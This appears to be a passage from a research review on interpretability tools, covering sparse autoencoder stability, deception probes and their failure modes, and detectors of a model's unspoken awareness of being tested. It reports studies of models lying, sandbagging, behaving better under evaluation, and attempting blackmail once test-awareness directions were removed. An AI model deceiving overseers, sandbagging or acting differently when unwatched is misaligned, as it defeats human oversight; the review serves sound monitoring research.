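Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data containing 80 patterns in general positions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while the features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run also occupied much the same subspace as those of other runs. But that subspace has far more dimensions than a plane. By one measure of effective dimension, it takes up about 60 percent of the whole space, so two such subspaces would overlap considerably by chance.

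Many unstable features respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing unstable features did less damage to the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even after accounting for how rarely the unstable ones fire. But the damage was averaged over ordinary text, so a feature that mattered only in a rare dangerous situation would hardly affect the result.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that some of the instability comes from training SAEs on text unlike anything the model has learned. They therefore let each model write the SAE's training text itself, starting from nothing but the marker that begins a document. For Pythia 2.8B, two seeds shared 29 percent of features with this text and 13 to 22 percent with three collections of instructions, which were unfamiliar to that model. The advantage disappeared when they compared it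 with web text. Here are the percentages of features shared by two seeds:

| Model | Its own text | The Pile | FineWeb (web pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 52.1 |
| Llama 1B | 55.2 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8 | 38.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3B | 18.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.1 | 10.7 | 9.4 |

Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models know. In five of seven models, though, self-generated text gave a smaller share of what they call fake features, which fire on more than a tenth of random token sequences. Self-generated text probably wouldn't solve the refusal problem, because a base model writing without a prompt will rarely write a harmful request to an assistant.

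### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

Researchers knew the weakness of naming features from their strongest inputs before SAEs became popular. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to single neurons in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset. In Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, several described someone taking out a document, a card or a walkie-talkie.

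This neuron was not unusual, since the neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four corpora. The annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14 percent of randomly chosen sets. But the figure for random directions in BERT's activation space was 82 percent, so the result for neurons is not good evidence that they mean something.

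Two facts about BERT's activations help explain this. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each corpus also occupies its own region, so the farthest sentences differ from one corpus to the next. What the farthest sentences in one corpus have in common may therefore not be what the direction represents.

SAE features should be less prone to this than neurons, because the activity penalty makes each feature respond to fewer things, but they can still have the problem. Dorrell describes a feature in a GPT-2 SAE that marks islands and beaches in web text, the kind of text the SAE was trained on. In computer code, the same feature fires inside nested indentation. Someone who labelled the feature on web text and then used it to monitor a coding assistant would often mistake nested indentation for islands and beaches.

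Dorrell also offers a way to detect when an SAE is being applied to text unlike its training data. He derived conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy and checked them on 14 million pairs of features. He found no violations on text like the SAE's training data or on English Wikipedia, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. The check doesn't show what a feature means in the new text, so a researcher still has to look at examples from it. She should also look at weaker activations, since the top ten examples show only the strongest.

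### Good labels for an untrained network

Researchers now use language models for most of the naming because there are tens of thousands of features. One model writes a description of a feature based on its examples, and the same or another model then uses the description to predict where the feature fires. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured this score for networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were similar to those for the trained models. The scores were close to chance only in a control that gave each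 token a new random vector every time it appeared.

The control suggests that the scores come from features that respond to particular words. A random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word, and "fires on the word *serendipitous*" is an accurate description of it. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. In the random networks, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in the trained models they responded to more varied tokens in later layers.

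The result therefore shows that a high average score can't establish that SAE features reflect anything the model learned, because regularities in the text alone can produce one. It doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar when they kept the model intact and restricted the SAE. Dictionaries whose directions or firing patterns had to stay random or nearly so scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

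Seed stability is a better test than description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the feature descriptions could still score well, but the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply. Researchers can run the same comparison on their own models. A feature that is both easy to describe and reproducible across seeds is better evidence than one that is only easy to describe.

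### Where each dictionary gets measured

Researchers also test SAE features by ablation. A feature fires at many tokens, so they have to pick one, and they commonly pick the token where it fires most strongly. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the test location then depends on the SAE being tested. A second SAE may have an almost identical feature that peaks at a different token, so the two features would be tested in different places.

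Noël compared six SAEs that Google had released for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For each pair of SAEs, he matched features with similar directions and checked whether they peaked at the same token. Between 30 and 48 percent of the matched features did, depending on the pair. Even among near-duplicates, the figure reached only 60 percent.

To see how much this matters, he trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, so that each feature would mean roughly the same thing in all of them, and varied one training choice at a time. He then calculated what share of the variation in measured effects looked like disagreement between SAEs about particular features. When he measured each SAE at its own preferred tokens, the share was 7.6 percent for Gemma-2-2B and 11.9 percent for Gemma-3-1B. At shared tokens, it fell to about zero for Gemma-2-2B and 2.4 percent for Gemma-3-1B. Another reasonable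 way of choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3 percent for Gemma-3-1B, so the size of the correction for that model is less certain.

More test text made the problem worse. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that peaked at the same token in two of these SAEs fell from 18 to 10 percent as the corpus grew sixteenfold, because the larger corpus had more tokens where the peaks could differ.

The unit of measurement can reverse a comparison. Noël compared the rarest features of a trained SAE with equally rare features of a partly random one. Ablating the trained SAE's features changed the model's predictions about 0.7 times as much as ablating the partly random SAE's features. But ablating a feature removes a vector, and the vectors differed in length between the two SAEs. Per unit of length removed, the trained SAE's features had about 1.7 times the effect.

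He recommends reporting the token positions and measuring every SAE at the same ones. This works only for features that fire at the same token in all the SAEs, which were 55 percent of those tested on Gemma-2-2B and 35 percent on Gemma-3-1B. It leaves out the features whose measured effects depended most on the choice of SAE.

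## Choosing the examples that train a deception probe

A probe needs labeled examples before training, unlike a sparse autoencoder, whose features researchers name afterward. For a deception probe, researchers label some responses as deceptive and others as honest. The probe can use any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to deception.

### From example pairs to a score

Many recent probes follow a recipe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Each training pair uses one factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and two system prompts (standing instructions to the model). One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest one. The researchers insert the statement as the response under both prompts instead of having the model write it, so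 only the instruction differs. They also leave out the last five tokens. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this keeps the probe from learning whether the finished statement is true.

Logistic regression then looks for the w and b that make

probability of "deceptive" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

high for activations h recorded under the dishonest prompt and low for those recorded under the honest one. To score a new response, researchers usually compute w·h + b at each token and average the results. The average can hide a short lie. If nine tokens of a response score 0 and one scores 5, the response averages 0.5, below an honest response that scores 0.6 throughout. Taking the highest token score instead would catch the lie, but a single odd token could then make an honest response look deceptive.

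AUROC, called AUC in earlier sections, is here the probability that a random deceptive response scores above a random honest one. For example, if three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs. The AUROC is then 7/9, or about 0.78. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers above lies.

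AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a monitor also needs a threshold for flagging answers. Researchers often choose one that flags 1 percent of ordinary answers. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that ranked one set of lies well but flagged none of them at such a threshold. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' released code set their probe's threshold incorrectly, using individual token scores instead of response averages. Correcting this lowered the share of role-play lies that the probe caught from 96 to 73.2 percent.

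### Why the prompt matters more than the facts

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on scenarios such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). It reached AUROCs above 0.96, though it sometimes fired on completely honest responses. To find out which training choices matter, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different combinations of four choices, then repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the percentage of variance in AUC that each choice explains.

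| Choice | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Layer | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Tokens used | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Variance is measured in squared units, so the ratio of 70.6 to 2.5 exaggerates the difference. Its square root is about 5.3, meaning that changing the prompts typically moved Gemma's AUC about five times as much as changing the facts.

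Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than particular content, but the design makes that result likely. Each statement appears under both prompts, so the probe can't use a statement's content to separate deceptive examples from honest ones. The 2.5 percent figure therefore doesn't show that training data matters little in general. A probe trained on real conversations, where lies and honest answers differ in wording, could depend much more on its data.

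They also tested whether prompts that name a type of deception work better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote prompt pairs for 16 types, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. The white-lie pair, for example, contrasts answering truthfully even when the truth is mildly negative with telling a pleasant lie to spare feelings. The researchers compared the resulting probes on ten deception datasets:

| Probe | Average AUC |
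|---|---|
| Default honest and dishonest prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

One universal probe gains 0.032 over the default, and matched probes gain 0.108. But the researchers chose the matched probes after seeing the results, so part of their gain could be luck. To check this, they repeatedly split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe also came first on the other half in 45 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance.

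A harder test is to choose the probe using only the type of deception. On artificial datasets for the 16 types, the matched probe beat the default in 12 cases and ranked in the top three in 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. This is decent evidence that matching helps, but not that the model has 16 separate kinds of deception, since the scores from six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with each other.

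The largest gain was on questions where models lie about well-known facts under pressure. The default probe scored 0.374 on these questions, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, a model acts as a Boeing spokesperson and tells the truth about a safety problem. The default probe flags this answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on outright lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for lying.

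### Lies on request and lies without instructions

Telling a model to deceive is a convenient way to get training examples, but auditors worry most about models that deceive without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested how well probes transfer between the two kinds of deception, in both directions, on Llama-3.1-70B. In the instructed setting, the system prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit something. In the spontaneous setting, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had.

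| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 | 0.893 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers. The last row shows the best version of the instructed probe, which Luikham trained at the final token of the prompt. The response hasn't begun at that point, so the probe can only have learned how the model represents the instruction or prepares to follow it. The probe still separates spontaneous lies from honest answers, which is good evidence that the instructed and spontaneous settings have something in common. The deception directions from the two settings had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about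 0.01 by chance.

Luikham suggests that training on spontaneous lies works better because their traces are subtler, or because the judge's noisier labels discouraged the probe from relying on features specific to one setting. The asymmetry could also arise without either of these causes. Suppose a model uses one number to represent whether it is deceiving and another to represent whether it was instructed to deceive. Instructed lies average (1, 2), spontaneous lies (1, 0) and honest answers (0, 0). The instructed probe then points along (1, 2) and the spontaneous probe along (1, 0), so the cosine similarity between them is 0.45. If each number also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3, the spontaneous probe has an AUROC of 0.99 on both kinds of lies. The instructed probe is nearly perfect on instructed lies but has an AUROC of only 0.85 on spontaneous ones, because it gives twice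 as much weight to the second number, which is only noise when the lies are spontaneous.

Classifiers that tell types of lie apart transferred much worse. One trained on instructed responses correctly labelled 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions. One trained on spontaneous responses correctly labelled 100 percent of instructed fabrications and 92 percent of instructed omissions.

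Results for other models are less encouraging. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on DolusChat, a dataset of paired truthful and deceptive chatbot answers. On two Llama models, the detectors separated prompted lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but were at or near chance on spontaneous lies. Incorrect labels may explain some of these failures. In one pair, a logistics system is supposed to hide that explosives passed its checkpoint, but both answers reveal it, including the one labelled deceptive.

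### One detector or several

Natarajan and colleagues see deception as too varied for a universal detector and advise organizations to match probes to the threats they care about. Luikham's results partly support this view. A classifier trained and tested in the same setting could tell fabrications from omissions fairly well, which suggests that the two leave different traces in the activations. However, using many probes increases false alarms. If 16 probes each independently flag 1 percent of honest responses, together they will flag about 15 percent. Real probes overlap in what they flag, so the total would be lower, but each would still need a stricter threshold than a probe used alone. An organization also has to know in advance which types of deception to expect.

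The opposing view is that probes are narrow because their training data is narrow, rather than because of the nature of deception. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, including logical, fictional and ethical claims. The probes mostly transferred across these kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. The researchers also found directions that worked for one kind of statement and were near chance on the others. A model can therefore have both general and specific directions, and a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that no general direction exists.

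More training data also seems to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found that probes for hidden side tasks in AI agents kept improving as their training set grew from 3,000 to about 153,000 examples.

A large training set doesn't make up for missing the right contrasts, as the controls below show for a probe trained on nearly 130,000 DolusChat responses. More varied prompts don't reliably help either. For each of 31 models, Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data and tested it on a broad mixture of prompted lies. The median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original recipe. This counts against a simple version of the view that broader data makes better probes, but it hardly tests matched probes, because each model's single probe had to cover the whole mixture.

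The two sides disagree mainly about new types of lies. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples of every type they tested it on, and they warn that new types may still evade broadly trained detectors. A fairer test of generality leaves one type out of training. When Al Zami and colleagues did this with datasets from Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on all the others averaged about 0.92 on the one left out. That average excludes the hardest dataset, in which the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Broad training therefore looks like the better default, and auditors can add matched probes for threats they can name.

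### Controls for wording, topic and instructions

The excluded dataset shows how a probe can detect wording instead of deception. Researchers had established that the model knew the answers, so its denials count as lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found that a probe on a Mistral model scored 0.14 on this kind of lie after training on other data. A probe trained on half of the dataset scored 0.94 on the other half, but it may have learned to recognize denials of knowledge, since nearly all the lies are such denials and many honest answers are not. On Llama's version of the dataset, checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

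Al Zami and colleagues therefore kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They then tested directions built from role-play, including one from characters who pretend not to know things. These directions separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions might. This test controls for wording but not topic, because the lies and the honest replies answer different questions. A researcher can check for topic differences by training a classifier on the text alone. Al Zami and colleagues did this for another direction, whose training questions contrast what the model knows with what nobody can know. The classifier told the two kinds of question apart 95 percent of the time. The same check would suit readouts of evaluation awareness, which might respond only to test-like wording.

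A control for style should contain honest text that resembles the deceptive examples. Natarajan and colleagues found that their default probe flagged harmless fiction. They also trained probes on prompts for jokes, role-play and other behaviour that isn't deceptive. These probes' scores clustered separately from the deception probes' scores, which suggests that the deception probes don't just detect unusual instructions.

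von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built controls for instructions. They collected false answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther and true answers from the same models as ordinary assistants. In this form, the system prompt gives away which answers are false, so they also inserted both answers under the character's prompt. Three further datasets pair truth with something that usually accompanies lies:

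- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt make a false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Character's belief:** the prompt gives the character a false belief, but doesn't ask the model to express it.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]".

These are the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for probes with different training data:

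| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| DolusChat | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Statements plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

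The instruction-trained probe falls below chance once both answers have the same prompt, so it probably relied on the prompt. The low results on the compliance test are just as informative, because a result near zero means the probe consistently detects something other than falsehood. Suppose the first coordinate represents falsehood and the second represents how far an answer departs from its instructions. If false answers average (1, 2) in training and true ones average (0, 0), the probe points along (1, 2). In the compliance test, false answers at (1, 0) score 1, while true answers at (0, 2) score 4.

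The probe in the last row avoids this because its training data includes questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer. In the invented model, an equal mixture of both kinds of example gives averages of (1, 1) for false answers and (0, 1) for true ones. The difference is (1, 0), which measures only falsehood. As von Klinski and colleagues say, the probe's perfect scores on the three added datasets are unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove these associations. Its score of 0.98 under the same prompt is stronger evidence because the training data contained no flat-earthers or similar characters.

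This probe's labels depend on whether an answer is factually correct, so it isn't specifically trained to flag misleading answers made up of true statements. In a dataset where the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, Ying and colleagues instead label true statements as lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe that tracks falsehood exactly as intended would therefore pass von Klinski and colleagues' test but fail Ying and colleagues'.

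## Choosing the concepts and word lists to test

A deception probe tests for a single concept. Many other tools compare a model's activity with a whole list of concepts and report the best match. If the right concept isn't on the list, they still report the nearest one that is.

### How a list produces a label

Network Dissection, or NetDissect, labels single neurons in image classifiers. It needs a probe dataset, which here means images in which people have outlined and named the objects. For each neuron and each concept, it computes the intersection over union:

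IoU = (area where the neuron is active and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of these is true)

The neuron gets the concept with the highest IoU, and researchers usually disregard scores below 0.04.

Suppose a neuron responds to escalators, but nobody labelled escalators in the images. It might score 0.10 for "stairs" and lower for every other label, so a researcher would call it a stairs neuron. If escalators had been labelled, "escalator" might have scored 0.40, but the researcher can't tell that from the 0.10.

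The label a neuron gets depends on the images in the dataset as well as the list of concept names. For example, a neuron might be active on every pool table and every horse, and nowhere else. If pool tables cover 97 units of area in the dataset and horses cover 3, the neuron scores 0.97 for "pool table" and 0.03 for "horse", which is below the threshold. If the proportions were reversed, the same neuron would be labeled "horse".

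A longer list is less likely to leave out the right concept but more likely to produce a good match by chance. If the scores of irrelevant concepts are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, the highest of 10 independent scores averages about 1.5s, the highest of 100 about 2.5s, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2s.

### One classifier explained with two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of the dataset by explaining the same model twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are parts of the Broden collection. The model sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

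Their simplest method predicts the model's choice of scene from the labelled objects in each picture, with a penalty that keeps the list of objects short. These are the most important objects for three scenes:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
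| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | mic, book, paper |

Both columns use the same model, so the dog in the corn field probably reflects Pascal's photographs. Dogs are much more common in Pascal, appearing in 12 percent of its images compared with 0.5 percent of ADE20k's.

NetDissect labeled 123 neurons with both datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues report very different labels for 60 of them in their main text and for 69 in their appendix. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled pool table with ADE20k (IoU 0.069) and horse with Pascal (0.171). Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether such neurons respond to both concepts, and found that only 7 of the 69 scored above 0.04 for both labels. That doesn't quite rule out the possibility for the rest, because a neuron can score below 0.04 for a rare concept even if it responds every time the concept appears, as with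 the invented pool-table neuron.

They also computed concept activation vectors, the directions used in TCAV, for 32 concepts that both datasets label. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.078, ranging in their examples from 0.267 for "ceiling" to −0.024 for "rock". Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, so the vectors were nearly unrelated. Yet each set of vectors detected its concepts well on its own dataset, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. They didn't compare vectors from two halves of ADE20k, which might also have differed considerably. But even the directions that Scherbakov and colleagues computed from just 8 stories a side had cosines of about 0.4, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

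Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much of the classifier any explanation from these images could capture. They retrained its last layer on each probe dataset to imitate the original predictions. The retrained classifier could use all the network's visual features, not just the labelled concepts, but it matched only 75.7 percent of predictions on ADE20k and 63.7 percent on Pascal. They therefore recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data.

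Later work has supported the finding about datasets. *CoProNN* (2024) found that Broden's "striped" images show animal patterns such as tiger stripes, while its "dotted" and "chequered" images show clothing, materials or computer drawings. A direction for "striped" could therefore partly represent animals. *CoProNN* also generated new images from the concept names alone, but these suited the animal classes no better. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that using a language model's full training data to avoid missing concepts is impractical. It suggests starting from a small dataset and searching for texts that may contain new concepts.

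Researchers no longer have to depend on objects outlined by hand. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user type in any concepts, which a second model then finds in the images. For the strongest activations of 512 neurons in a scene classifier, the resulting labels had an average IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for labels based on human outlines. But the second model assigns each pixel to the most likely concept among those the user typed, so the nearest-item problem remains, except that the list of concepts now comes from the user instead of the dataset.

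More concepts don't necessarily give better explanations, either. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) explained the same image-model neurons with three lists and scored each by how well the explanations predicted the neurons' activity:

| List | Concepts | Correlation with real activity |
|---|---|---|
| Class names, Broden labels and common nouns | 8,438 | 0.377 |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 0.356 |
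| Class names only | 1,000 | 0.338 |

The paper suggests that the longest list did worse than the mixed one because it is noisier and lacks precise terms for the images. Replacing the model that matches words to pictures lowered the score even more, to 0.324.

### Concepts that are harder than the answer

An explanation such as "the model predicts *bathroom* because it detects a toilet" implies that the model can recognize toilets. In their second experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the concepts in explanations are at least as easy to learn as the classes they explain. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on features from a standard image network and scored them by normalized average precision, so that rare and common labels could be compared fairly.

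The median score was 7.6 percent for Broden concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes. For a dataset of birds, it was 2.3 percent for the concepts and 65.9 percent for the species. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3, and the five leading concepts in one explanation of it all scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9 to "screen door" at 9.6. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, and they recommend leaving out any concept that is harder to learn than the class being explained.

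That rule seems too strict, because a model can combine several weak cues into a strong one. If five independent detectors are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 84 percent of the time, so the answer is easier to get right than any of the cues. Some of the low scores may also come from having too few labels, since a concept needed only a little over ten positive images to be included. The result is still a good reason to test whether the model detects a concept before using that concept to explain a decision.

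### Where the limit of 32 comes from

In the third experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants online and showed them photographs with explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts. The participants ticked the concepts they saw in each photograph, and these ticks determined which of four scenes the explanation predicted. Another group saw ten example images for each scene instead.

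| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Longer explanations took more time and made people miss more concepts, but prediction accuracy hardly changed. The limit of 32 comes mostly from a separate question about preferences. Participants saw how accurate explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts were, then chose which they preferred. 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 percent chose 64. They had no option between 32 and 64, so the limit is approximate. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers debugging a model might accept more complexity than these participants.

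The limit applies to how many concepts an explanation shows a person, not to how many a researcher tests. A tool could compare a neuron with 1,000 concepts and show the five best matches, but the reader would need to know that those five were chosen from 1,000.

### Which words reveal that a model suspects a test?

Word lists play the same part in language models. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so auditors want to detect this recognition even when the model doesn't mention it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* turns the Jacobian lens into a detector with a very short list:

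score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 control words

The probabilities come from the lens, and the score is averaged over a band of middle and later layers. The control words are unrelated nouns such as "recipe" and "guitar", which correct for activations that favour ordinary nouns in general.

Anthropic's researchers tried this on transcripts of automated audits of Claude Opus 4.6. They took labels from a natural-language autoencoder, another interpretability tool, which describes an activation in words. It had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The two-word score separated these from 594 other positions with an AUC of 0.853. The score also rose when the researchers steered the model toward "test", and fell on all eleven sets of evaluation prompts when they rewrote the prompts to look more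 like real use.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested the same two words on a Qwen model they had trained to put a special symbol in its answer when it takes a prompt to be an evaluation. They read the activations just before the model began its reasoning and measured how well each score predicted the symbol. They also tried a longer list, with words such as "exam", "benchmark", "graded" and "placeholder".

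| Prompts | Two words minus control words | Longer list minus deployment words |
|---|---|---|
| Real user chats (WildChat) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| Reasoning questions (BBH) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| Harmful requests with test cues (EvalAwareBench) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Agent tasks edited to hint at a test (Triggers) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The longer list scores 0.186 higher, but the two columns differ in what they subtract as well as in list length. The longer list's score subtracts words that suggest ordinary use, such as "real", "customer" and "product", and some of the gain could come from subtracting them.

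The longer list also had an advantage in how it was selected. Donnelly and colleagues compared 22 lens scores and picked this one because it had the highest median on these same four sets of prompts, whereas Anthropic had fixed the two words beforehand. Their test of 12 neutral directions gives some idea of how much luck could contribute. Under the procedure they used for probes, the 95th percentile at this position was 0.692. The procedure for the lens was different, but 0.717 doesn't look far above that. They also report scores under other system prompts for three benchmarks that were not used in the selection. The longer list scored between 0.49 and 0.59 on these, and the two words between 0.35 and 0.56. These results are somewhat uncertain because the model marked about 90 percent or more of the prompts on two of the benchmarks, which leaves few unmarked ones for comparison.

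The reasoning questions deserve little weight in either column because their prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without these questions, the medians are 0.519 and 0.657.

None of this explains why the two words did so much better in Anthropic's test. One likely reason is the labels. Anthropic compared two readouts of the same activations, which can agree because both are wrong in the same way. Donnelly and colleagues predicted something the model would do later, possibly after detecting a clue during its reasoning. They also trained the model further, but fitted the lens on the version from before that training.

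A word list that works for one kind of test awareness may miss another. "Fictional" and "simulation" suit a staged scenario, such as an audit in which the model works for an invented company, but a multiple-choice chemistry question looks like a test without being fictional. The Qwen model's symbol mostly tracks exam-like questions. Across 3,176 prompts, it had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the original model's remarks that a prompt looked like a test question, but −0.09 with its remarks that the user was trying to test it. Both lists are also entirely in English, although He and colleagues saw Chinese words at the top of a Qwen model's readout for English text.

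To compare the two word lists fairly, researchers would need to score both lists on both sets of transcripts, once subtracting the control words and once subtracting the deployment words. This would separate the effect of the word lists from the effects of the subtraction and the transcripts.

Anthropic's researchers made another list for a blackmail experiment by going through the lens readouts on six blackmail prompts and picking 28 tokens that clearly referred to an artificial situation, such as "fake", "mock" and "dummy". Removing the directions for these tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same prompts cut the share of responses that mentioned a test from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Choosing the words after seeing the readouts is reasonable here because the experiment tested whether these particular representations influence the model. Using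 the same transcripts to measure how well the list detects awareness of being tested would overstate its performance.

### Whether a benchmark favours the method that supplied its concepts

Benchmarks for interpretability methods need concepts as well, and one source is the labels that another tool has already produced. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, took 500 concepts for each of four model layers from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. A language model then wrote texts with each concept, and the studied model supplied ordinary responses without it. The test texts included difficult cases that use a related word in a different sense. These are the average AUROCs for detecting the concepts in two Gemma models:

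| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 |
| SAE feature that the label came from | 0.695 |

The SAE features scored far below the difference of means, even though the design might be expected to favour SAEs because every concept on the list has a matching SAE feature. The labels seem to be largely responsible. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the training examples to find the best feature for each concept, the score rose by 0.222, closing about nine-tenths of the gap. They say that the automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

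Taking concepts from a method's own labels can therefore raise its score by leaving out everything the method missed, and lower it when the labels are wrong. Suppose an SAE has features for 60 of the 100 concepts that matter, and detects those with an AUROC of 0.9 and the rest with 0.5, for a true average of 0.74. A benchmark built from its own labels would give 0.9 if all the labels were right. If 30 percent were wrong and scored 0.5, it would give 0.78, which is close to the true average only because the two errors nearly cancel.

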